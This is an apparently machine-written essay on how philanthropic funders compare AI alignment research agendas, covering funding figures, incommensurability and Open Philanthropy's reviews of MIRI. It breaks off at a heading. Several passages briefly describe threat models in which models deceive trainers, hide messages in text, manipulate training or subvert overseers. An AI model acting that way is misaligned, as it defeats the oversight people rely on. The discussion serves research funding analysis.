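# How Philanthropic Funders Compare Alignment Research Agendas That Share No Common Measure

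## Who pays for alignment research outside the AI companies, and what must they choose between?

AI alignment is the effort to steer advanced AI systems to act "as we intend them to, without unintentional or harmful behaviours", by methods that keep working as the systems grow more capable (UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Much of this research happens inside AI companies. A handful of very rich donors pay for most of the rest, which happens in nonprofit laboratories, universities and small independent groups. These donors have to divide their money among researchers who disagree about what could go wrong and what would help.

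An alignment agenda is a research programme with its own account of how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers whose agendas share assumptions about the problem and about what counts as progress form a school. Each agenda also has a threat model, a specific account of how advanced AI would cause serious harm. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe the three threats that most concern Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety: extreme misuse, such as the design of bioweapons; loss of human control over AI agents; and change too fast for military and political institutions to keep up. Alignment research mostly addresses loss of control.

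### Five agendas

Oversight by training is the closest to ordinary product work. Developers reward or correct a model's outputs until it behaves well, then do the same with the next model. According to Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, supporters of this approach have to assume, among other things, that progress stays smooth and that models do not easily learn to deceive their trainers.

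Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model by splitting the trained network into parts and testing what each part computes. Those who aim to fully reverse-engineer a model want results that hold in the worst case, where a capable model can fool the people supervising it.

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and of what it tends to do, such as sabotage a task. As Berger and Oehlsen point out, finding a danger does not remove it, so the value of evaluations depends on someone acting on the results.

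The mathematical theory of agents studies idealised decision-makers more than existing models. Some of its theorists worry that nobody will ever write down human preferences exactly, so a very capable agent maximising an almost-right goal would cause disaster. They look for agents that settle for "good enough" instead.

Governance-linked technical work develops the engineering that would be needed to put rules about AI into practice. *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* gives the examples of working out how to enforce limits on computing power and how an outsider could audit a model without weakening its security.

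Suppose a company trains its new model to refuse every dangerous request in a large test set. A supporter of oversight by training would count that as progress. An interpretability researcher who plans for the worst case would consider it weak evidence of safety, since a deceptive model would pass too. An agent theorist would ask why the result should hold for a much more capable successor. Some funders hold several of these views at once. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research had two separate aims, developing techniques for AI agents of roughly human ability and developing techniques that could scale to superintelligence. Berger and Oehlsen write that in its early years the organisation deliberately funded many grantees who disagreed with one another about both the risks and the remedies.

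### The funders

Donors mostly leave the choice to grantmakers, who investigate and recommend grants with other people's money. Donations to AI safety used to be small, totaling around $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. The fullest recent count is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a grant platform that is itself on the list. The figures below are in millions of dollars, as of 1 November 2026.

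| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own statements |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; no published list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring material, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its stated upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Target in a job posting |
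| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Its main round; smaller rounds still pending |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate; awards not yet announced |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Estimate from a multi-year pledge |
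| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 | Estimate |
| Total (arithmetic) | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient's share is 72% of the listed total for 2025 and 54% of the expected total for 2026. The table covers AI safety as a whole, including policy work and training programmes, and nobody publishes a comparable table for alignment research alone. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives narrower figures for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, with $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion on track for 2026. Using $351 million instead of $409 million would lower the 2025 share only to 69%.

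The apparent fall to 54% is much less secure because it depends on an expected $450 million from the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, a figure based on an estimate and a withdrawn target. Without those two funders, Coefficient's share would be 71%, almost unchanged. Forecasts in this field also miss by a lot, in both directions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million.

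Some of the money also appears twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Manifund considers such overlaps too small to change the overall picture, which seems right. But the donors overlap too. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supply most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz is also personally paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is paying for the rest. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the couple's remaining fortune at about $21 billion, nearly half of it already in their foundation. Coefficient has been looking for other donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from them that year, across all causes.

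Governments and companies also pay for outside research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for some 60 projects, with money from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and others. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* says awards are typically £50,000 to £1 million. It reports that OpenAI contributed because it thinks somebody should support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods do not scale. The argument for philanthropic funding is roughly the same. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at the companies, already work on training models to behave.

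Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar, as opposed to the average dollar. It usually falls as funding grows (economists call this diminishing returns), because the strongest people and projects tend to get funded first. The most important agenda in the field can therefore be a poor place for the next grant if companies have already hired most of the people who could do it well.

Coefficient's recent grants show what a grantmaker has to weigh. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. That is more than the other funders in the table gave in 2025 combined. Coefficient's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control (getting useful work out of a model while assuming it is trying to subvert its overseers), and $68 million over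 three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and publishes the data. Another $10 million went to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute to bring mathematicians into safety research. It is hard to think of evidence that a grantmaker could use to decide whether to give the next million dollars to Resolution or to Epoch.

### When a funder has to rank

Funders need such a finding only when they have too little money for all the good projects. If six good projects each want $1 million, a funder with $8 million can pay for all six and only has to tell the good projects from the bad. A funder with $4 million must also compare the good projects with each other to choose four.

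In the first situation, a funder asks whether a grant would do more good than saving the money or spending it on another cause. This sets a bar from outside the field, which a project either meets or doesn't. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient wants each dollar it grants to do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone with an income of $50,000. Grantmakers rarely calculate this for AI safety, but it illustrates what a bar is. A grantmaker can ask whether a project in agent theory meets the bar without looking at interpretability.

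In the second situation the projects compete with each other. If v(x) is the good that an agenda does with x dollars, a funder with a fixed budget should keep moving money until the slope of v, the marginal value, is the same for every agenda it supports. This requires a value for each agenda in the same units, which the schools do not agree on. Some funders ask for these values directly. On Lightcone Commons, each evaluator (a person who rates applications for a funder) draws a curve of marginal value for every applicant (*Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026).

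The field has at different times been short of good applicants and short of money. An evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021. With money left over, it was useful to create more applicants through training and recruitment. By 2023 the word among grantmakers was that money had run short. One fast grant round had attracted many more promising applications than it could pay for, and the Long-Term Future Fund could not afford every grant it wanted to make. This was hearsay, but it mattered because training more researchers looks much less attractive when existing ones cannot get funding. The same evaluator found an abundance of worthy causes in 2024 and even more strong applications in 2025, many from groups whose needs had outgrown what the fund could support.

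In late 2026, Coefficient Giving has plenty of money but few grantmakers. It committed $352 million in August alone and describes staff time as the main limit on its impact. It also expects to keep rejecting good proposals to leave room for its most important bets. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work full time, which would make each responsible for roughly $30 million to $60 million of the 2026 total. In his two and a half years at Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that plausibly met the funding bar rejected or left waiting too long because nobody had time to assess them.

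He was encouraging readers to become grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours, which reports the same shortage, gets most of its funding from Coefficient, so confirmation from someone with less at stake would help. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient under its old name, agreed that the team had had too few grantmakers. He added that when it looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Part of the staff shortage may therefore be a shortage of the kind of project that a grantmaker has to go out and create.

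Small open funders, by contrast, have to rank applications that have already passed review. The platform grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in 2026 for a pot of $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received money. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

Both kinds of funder compare agendas in late 2026, though Coefficient does much of its comparing before any application arrives. A grantmaker who spends a free week on a theory group has put that group ahead of an interpretability group whose proposal nobody has read. Hazell reports that Coefficient paused its open call for AI governance partly to free staff to find and start projects themselves. That was a judgement about the marginal value of an hour of staff time, and it needs a common measure as much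 as a judgement about dollars does.

More money may be coming. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. His projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market, and Stan cautions that The Next Web, which published the article, had not independently verified Coefficient's expectations. Anthropic has since gone public, according to Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen, who founded Manifund, also asks what would happen if the frontier companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that a good deal of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI. One person he consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% for such a crash and would have guessed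 higher. After such a crash, Coefficient would have to choose among good proposals because it could not fund them all, as the small funds already do, and far more organisations would depend on its choices than in 2023.

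## In what sense can alignment agendas not be compared?

Whether a funder can rank agendas well when money is short depends on what the researchers disagree about. They can disagree about facts, such as how likely each threat model is, about method, meaning what counts as evidence or progress, or about values, meaning which outcomes matter most. It helps to ask whether they would still disagree about where the next dollar should go if they agreed on the probability of every threat model.

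"Incommensurable" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, two things have no common unit. For example, no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, but the diagonal is still longer. *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made the word famous, uses nearly the same example to answer critics who thought he meant that rival theories can't be compared at all. That is the strong sense, which the philosopher Ruth Chang calls incomparability. It means that neither thing is better, they are not equally good, and no other ranking holds between them.

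A mathematical theory of agents and the interpretability of current models make a good test case because they differ so much. Agent theorists try to define what an agent is, whatever its hardware, and to prove what properties any safe agent must have, hoping to use the results later to design a safe system. Interpretability researchers who use sparse coding split the activity inside an existing model into features, match the features to concepts people recognise, and look for signs of deception among them. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, 50 to 100 people work full time on sparse coding and three on the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents. Coefficient Giving helps fund both.

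### Agendas for different worlds

The reviewers at Arb Research gave most agendas a "target case", meaning the levels of alignment difficulty at which the work would help. They took the scheme from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, its goals are short-term, and it cannot easily deceive anyone without practice. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive their trainers at the first attempt, hide messages in ordinary text and manipulate their own training. The pessimistic case lies in between. This table counts the labels, leaving out the entries on individual companies.

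| Family of agendas | Average | Pessimistic | Worst | No single label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping and controlling behaviour | 16 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Theory | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| All others | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 19 | 18 | 12 |

Of the 62 labeled agendas, 37 are for worlds where alignment is harder than average. Sparse coding is for the average case, while agent foundations (the broader field of agent theory) and the learning-theoretic agenda are for the worst case.

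The labels are rough. Arb Research calls them a best guess and spent only about two hours on each entry. It never defines its most common label, "average", which presumably replaced the "optimistic" label it does define. Researchers have also disputed their labels. Alex Altair, whose agent-foundations work was labelled worst-case in the *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024*, commented that it was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case". The broad pattern, with theory meant for worlds where alignment is hard and behavioural training for worlds where it is easier, would hold even after many such corrections.

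Choosing a case to work on also differs from predicting that it will happen. Someone could give the worst case a 10% chance and still work on it because few others do. Two researchers who target different cases may therefore agree on the facts.

### Facts

Many disputes, however, are factual. According to Arb Research, the leaders of five AI companies have publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from about 0% to 25%. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a March post on the blog Windows on Theory, presents it as good news that, on several measures, models become more aligned as they become more capable, though too slowly for the rising stakes. A researcher who thinks the worst case is likely would trust those measures no more than they would trust a passed refusal test.

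Two factual questions matter most for agent theory and sparse coding. The first is whether dangerous systems will resemble today's. Supporters of a small agenda called High-Actuation Spaces warn that later AI may run on a different kind of computation, in which case tools for looking inside current models would not transfer. The second is how much time is left. Company leaders' dates for the full automation of AI research range from mid-2027 to 2035, and a theory that must be finished before anyone can build on it looks much better if the later date is right.

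Suppose that an interpretability grant lowers the risk of catastrophe by three units if future systems resemble today's and by nothing if they do not, while a theory grant lowers it by one unit either way. Interpretability is then the better grant whenever the chance of resemblance is above one third. A donor who puts that chance at 70% and a donor who puts it at 20% will back different agendas, but they will back the same one if they come to agree on the chance. The real numbers are unknown, but both grants affect the same risk. When two people disagree over a fact, at least one of them is wrong, as the chapter *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* puts it. So disagreement over facts leaves agendas comparable in principle, and in practice donors need to hedge by deciding how much weight to give each threat model.

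### Method

Full reverse engineering and agent foundations both have the worst-case label, and researchers in both work on the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations. Of the 13 core problems listed in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems*, this one has the most agendas addressing it, 29. Two people could agree that the worst case is certain and that this is the problem to solve, and still disagree about which group to fund.

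The groups would disagree because they count different things as progress. A reverse engineer identifies a component of a model, changes it and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. This experiment establishes nothing about agents in general. Kosoy and her colleague Alexander Appel have published regret bounds, which are proofs of how far an agent can fall short of the best available strategy and involve no existing model. Standards differ even within interpretability. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability*, some researchers have given up on complete reverse engineering and judge their tools by results on proxy tasks, which are simpler stand-ins for the safety problem.

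Kuhn's account of rival paradigms fits alignment agendas fairly well. A paradigm gives scientists puzzles and the tools for solving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that theories from different paradigms are "incommensurable" in that there is no common measure for assessing them. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) argues that the ordinary procedures of a science cannot settle a choice between paradigms, because those procedures depend on one of the paradigms in dispute. Each side therefore ends up arguing in a circle. The book's chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View* describes schools with different paradigms as always slightly at cross-purposes.

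The agent theorist Abram Demski describes his own field similarly. In a passage that Arb Research quotes, he recalls a decade in which research partners began with common projects and drifted apart over "matters of taste". He adds that in spring 2025 his circle seemed to arrive at a shared space again, so the drift can reverse. But these colleagues had long talked to each other, and agent theorists and interpretability researchers start further apart.

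Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five standards that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in new findings. But scientists interpret each criterion differently, and the criteria often conflict. Copernicus's system, for example, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it decades later. Interpretability does better on accuracy, since researchers can test its claims on real models, while agent theory does better on scope. Fruitfulness depends on how one counts. Arb Research lists 44 outputs for sparse coding and six for the learning-theoretic agenda, but the smaller learning-theoretic group produced two per person and the sparse coding group fewer than one.

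The philosopher Samir Okasha used a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that no acceptable rule can turn separate rankings on the five criteria into one overall ranking. Suppose that the order of three agendas is A, B, C by accuracy, B, C, A by scope and C, A, B by simplicity. A then beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two and C beats A on two, so going by the majority of criteria gives no overall ranking. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* replies to Okasha by appealing to the subjective elements that Kuhn allowed into scientific judgement. A funder can always settle the order by deciding how much accuracy a gain in scope is worth, but another funder can reasonably decide differently.

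Agreeing on the probability of every threat model would not end a disagreement over method, or not for long. Researchers who disagree about what each new result shows could start the year with the same probabilities and end it with different ones. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported poor results from sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, on practical tasks, and then gave that research lower priority. The team shared a standard for judging those results, but an agent theorist might learn almost nothing from them, and the DeepMind team might learn as little from a new regret bound. The two sides could in theory agree beforehand on how to interpret every possible result, but doing so would require the common measure they lack.

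This doesn't make every method equally good. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling the criteria of theory choice "values", since the word suggests that scientists choose them freely. If one method finds the truth more often than another, a long enough record should show it. Researchers who prepare for a deceptive superintelligence have no such record, and may not get one in time. Kuhn's scientists were also choosing between theories that could not both be right, while a funder can consistently pay for both a theorem and an experiment.

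### Values

Differences in values are smaller here, since most agent theorists and most interpretability researchers want to prevent a loss of human control. But tools for finding hidden misbehaviour could also protect the users of today's products, while a theory of agents would do little for them and would be valuable almost entirely for preventing a permanent catastrophe. Two donors could therefore agree on every probability and still rank the two grants differently, if one cares mainly about people now alive and the other cares equally about all future generations.

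MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, study what to do when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. They favour an approach that resembles ordinary decision-making under risk, which multiplies an option's value under each theory by the probability of that theory and adds up the results. But this works only if the theories' units are comparable. Suppose a donor gives equal weight to two moral views. On one, which prioritises distant generations, the theory grant scores 10 points and the interpretability grant 4. On the other, which prioritises people now alive, they score 1 and 3. The averages are 5.5 and 3.5, so theory wins. Multiplying the second view's points by ten doesn't change what that view recommends, but the averages become 10 and 17, so interpretability wins. Neither view determines how its points convert into the other's.

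For theories without a shared unit, MacAskill and his co-authors propose rescaling each one so that its scores vary by the same amount across the available options. This gives each theory equal influence, but it can discard important information. With only two grants, the rescaled scores are equally far apart under every theory, so the grant favored by theories with more combined probability always ranks higher, even if the stakes seem enormous under the theories that favor the other. Adding a third grant can change the scaling, and with it the order of the first two.

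Agreeing on probabilities cannot resolve this problem, since the donor in the example had no factual uncertainty to begin with. Whether the dispute has a right answer is controversial. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* says that two people can legitimately hold contradictory values without either being wrong. MacAskill and his co-authors treat a moral theory as something that could be true, so they think it makes sense to assign it a probability. On their view, a donor may be mistaken about values, but better forecasts about AI would not reveal the mistake.

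### Does ranking agendas prove that they are comparable?

One could object that alignment agendas can't be incommensurable, because funders rank them all the time. Coefficient Giving has to decide how much funding agent theory and interpretability each get, and Lightcone Commons collects its evaluators' value curves.

Economists have a precise version of this argument. If a person can rank any two options, and the rankings never go in a circle, then one can assign numbers to a finite list of options so that the person always prefers the option with the higher number. A consistent funder therefore behaves as if it had a measure of value. But the numbers only describe that funder's choices. Another consistent funder may need different numbers, and the method doesn't show which funder is closer to the truth. People also choose between careers, and between countries to live in, without a common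 unit for measuring them. So everyday ranking is weak evidence for a common measure, though it counts against the strongest claim, that no comparison between schools means anything.

Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) offers a better test. Suppose a grantmaker has studied a theory project and an interpretability project and thinks neither is better. The theory project then improves slightly, say by gaining one more month of a good researcher's time at no extra cost. If the projects had been exactly equal, the improved one would now be better, so if the grantmaker still has no preference, they were not equal to begin with.

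Some philosophers explain such cases by ignorance or by the vagueness of "better". Ignorance alone doesn't quite explain them if the funder has exact probabilities and values. That funder would have an expected value for each project, however uncertain the facts, so any improvement would break a tie. If the extra month doesn't change a grantmaker's mind, they probably have no exact numbers for these projects, even if a scoring form has fields for them.

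Chang goes further and argues that the projects can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A brilliant interpretability project is clearly better than a hopeless theory project. If the theory project is improved in tiny steps until it is brilliant too, no single step seems large enough to make the two projects incomparable. The two brilliant projects must therefore be comparable, even though neither is better and they are not equal. The weak point is the premise about tiny steps, since similar reasoning would imply that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed one at a time. If the premise fails, some pairs of good projects may be incomparable.

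For a funder, the difference between parity and incomparability matters less than which projects are hard to compare. Reviewers from different schools can often agree that a weak project is worse than an excellent one. The hard comparisons are between good projects, and a funder without enough money for all of them has to choose among them.

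## How do grantmakers judge work whose assumptions they do not share?

At Coefficient Giving, the choice between good projects usually starts with one grantmaker, the investigator. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises placements for junior grantmakers, staff go through incoming proposals, investigate the promising ones and write them up. They also look for projects that nobody has proposed yet, interview outside experts about them, and assess each for importance, neglectedness and tractability.

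Importance is how much is at stake, neglectedness is how little others are doing, and tractability is how much progress more work would buy. Someone who doubts agent theory can still count the people working on it, so outsiders can judge neglectedness fairly easily. Importance depends on the threat model and tractability on what counts as progress, so a write-up's judgment of either reflects the assumptions of the investigator or of the experts they chose to call.

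The investigator then submits the write-up to senior leadership, and they discuss whether to give "conditional approval". Open Philanthropy said this stage often took one to two weeks and typically needed nothing from the applicant. The grants team then checks legal and transparency requirements, and Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to a partner that holds the money. Coefficient tells grantees that over 99% of recommended grants eventually go through. The decision is therefore effectively made at conditional approval, when the leaders know the project mainly through the investigator's account.

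Few people did this work for technical research until recently. When a critic guessed that Open Philanthropy had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical safety, Favaloro did not dispute the number but replied that he had spent the past few months building a team to supplement the one colleague he named. That team made $40 million in grants in 2024, and Coefficient Giving expected it to pass $130 million in 2025. In 2026 Coefficient sought at least ten more grantmakers and generalists for its work on AI and biosecurity. According to the listing, *Grantmakers / Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks*, each grantmaker would be responsible for at least $10 million a year, or $5,000 per hour over a 2,000-hour working year.

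### Five results from MIRI

Open Philanthropy once spent a great deal of time evaluating a small grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The nonprofit began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, wrote for years about the dangers of advanced AI, and turned to full-time technical research in 2013, mainly on agent foundations. Its early warnings had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to start working on AI risk. But MIRI was outside academia, and few people had the background to judge its research. So in 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to choose five recent results it considered particularly noteworthy, and sought reviews of them.

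Four of the five papers were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to statements that logic already settles but that are too hard to check. One reviewer's example was the claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is 7. Classical probability theory treats this claim as either certain or impossible, but someone who cannot compute the digit would sensibly say one in ten. The remaining paper was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

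Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student whether MIRI's arguments were sound, how new the results were and how hard they would be to achieve. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) also judged whether the work would make AI safer. The fifth result, on "logical induction", was still confidential, so only Christiano and a staff member, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers met for a full day. At $5,000 an hour, Dewey's 100 hours alone would correspond to $500,000 of grants today, the amount MIRI received.

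Most of the reviewers considered the work nontrivial but unimpressive. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers had the impression that the five results together matched what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The paper on self-reasoning programs did better with its outside reviewer, who estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. Reviewers disagreed about a draft by Kosoy, the agent theorist.

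In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), two outside reviewers disagreed about the difficulty and originality of one paper, though both considered its result unimportant. The paper described an algorithm for predicting outcomes that become known only after ever longer delays. The first reviewer thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the result and a month or two to write it up correctly. They found gaps in the proof and complained that MIRI had overlooked earlier research that already allowed unlimited delays. The second thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two, and knew of no other paper on unlimited delays.

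Open Philanthropy considered promising MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which MIRI could have used to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. Its staff had doubts about MIRI's research but thought they might be wrong, because MIRI had worked on the problem for many years when few others had. They also valued having some pessimists in the field, wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on explaining the alignment problem, and felt they owed it something for the time it had spent on the review.

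Open Philanthropy learned a good deal about the papers from the reviews, but much less about how much money the school should get. It still felt that a case could be made for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it settled on the figure it thought would best signal its attitude.

### The second opinion

Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it would probably stop funding MIRI within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. It then made a series of larger grants.

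| Year | Grant | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | A figure to signal its attitude |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Aim of paying about half of MIRI's budget |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Combined judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Combined judgments of the same committee |

Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017 mainly because of one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a result the outside reviewers never saw in 2016. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher who, according to Open Philanthropy, was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning and had impressed at least one of its close advisers. It had not previously found anyone with those qualities who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants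 in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, but wrote that there was now a more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This standard differs from the one the 2016 reviewers applied. An agenda that most experts dislike can still meet it, and a funder that supports many long shots may be right to use it. But many unusual agendas could meet it too, which is perhaps why Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally make a comparable grant on the strength of one such review.

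It was reasonable to give one good review so much weight, because good reviews were expected to be rare. MIRI had predicted that the 2016 reviewers probably would not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress. For example, a funder might give an agenda a 50% chance of being valuable, and expect a reviewer to be unimpressed 80% of the time if it is and 90% of the time if it is not. One unimpressed reviewer would then lower the chance only to 47%, while one enthusiastic reviewer would raise it to 67%.

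Negative reviews still add up, however. With the same numbers, nine unimpressed reviewers and one enthusiast would leave the funder at 41%, below where it started. Open Philanthropy had reasons not to count this way, since the earlier outsiders had read different papers and it trusted the new reviewer more than most. But a funder that keeps asking experts until one is enthusiastic, and then remembers mainly that one, will eventually find support for almost any agenda.

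The later increases owed even less to new evidence about the research. For both the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee had set the amount. Annual support had grown almost ninefold, though the published opinion of MIRI's research had barely changed. MIRI (2020) calculated that it would now receive $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its expected budget, including some money from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had joined Open Philanthropy as a donor. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) had noted that the funder usually preferred to pay no more than half, so that grantees stayed independent.

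### Whom to ask

A funder who does not share a school's assumptions can ask for reviews from people inside the school, people outside it, or outsiders who agree to accept its assumptions for the sake of argument.

Insiders know things that a paper leaves out. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016), who was MIRI's executive director, agreed with several critics that two of MIRI's papers were not very interesting separately. One paper handled logical relationships between claims and the other handled statistical patterns in them. Soares thought the interesting point was that the simplest methods for doing each did not work together. The attempt to combine them led to logical induction. Outsiders reading one paper at a time were unlikely to notice this conflict.

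Insiders have usually staked their careers on their school's assumptions, so they are poorly placed to tell a funder whether those assumptions are true. Christiano was the closest thing to an insider on Open Philanthropy's panel. He had worked with MIRI, had thought about these problems the longest, and tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy allowed that he might simply understand the research better, but his optimism could equally have come from familiarity, and the reviews don't show which.

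Outside reviewers have less at stake in the school of research they are judging, but they often have a stake in other research. The four advisers had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out a rival list of research problems closer to ordinary machine learning. MIRI (2016) pointed out that Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund work on that list. One of the academics disclosed working on a related question and finding MIRI's version of it less interesting.

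Outsiders may also judge the work by the wrong standard. Open Philanthropy asked the academics how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had written beforehand that the ideas most useful for safe AI would probably look simple, and that reviewers would think they could have come up with them. He thought that when a MIRI result looked hard, it showed that MIRI was still confused about the subject. He may be right, but if a group expects its best work to look easy and its worst to look impressive, peer reviewers will find it very hard to show that the work is weak.

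One of the advisers preferred research on a popular reinforcement learning method that is known to make systems too optimistic about their prospects, and on an algorithm that corrects this flaw. Soares agreed that this was good work but thought machine learning researchers would do it anyway, so MIRI could add more elsewhere. The adviser compared the value of the two kinds of research, but a funder needs to compare their marginal value, as Soares did.

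In a conditional review, the reviewer tries to judge the quality of the work separately from the truth of its assumptions. Open Philanthropy gave its advisers a form with questions on whether the obstacle that MIRI was trying to remove was real, how much the paper helped if it was, and how promising the work was overall. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had told MIRI that the advisers would rate progress on MIRI's own agenda separately from its value for reducing AI risk.

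Both advisers who reviewed the paper on self-reasoning programs doubted that the obstacle was real but thought the paper made progress on it. For the other two papers with published reviews, the advisers thought the results made little progress on the obstacle even if it was real. So they objected to more than MIRI's assumptions. A funder who had asked only for an overall rating might have missed this difference.

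A review that takes a paper's assumptions as given leaves the funder to estimate how likely those assumptions are to hold. The two advisers on the self-reasoning paper still reached different conclusions overall. One thought the work about as promising as other safety research, because its assumptions were somewhat less plausible but the case for it was much stronger if they held. The other thought it less promising than usual.

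Another of the second adviser's reasons was that if AI systems reasoned by proving theorems, powerful AI would probably be a long way off, so the problem would be less urgent. Granting a paper's assumption can therefore change how soon the problem must be solved and what the alternatives are, as well as the paper's value, and a reviewer has to decide how much else to change.

Asking reviewers to assume a school's threat model doesn't make them share its idea of progress. Soares expected the advisers to be uncomfortable rating MIRI's progress on its own terms, because most of them did not really understand why it cared about logical uncertainty. He attributed most of the disagreement to two other questions: how hard it is to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how far basic research can influence what kind of AI comes first. These are disputes about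 facts, so the funder could at least assign probabilities to the answers. He was less hopeful about the choice of problems, which he said depends on mathematical intuition that is very hard to pass on. He thought a longer record of problems solved or not solved would make that choice easier to judge.

### Evidence from medical research

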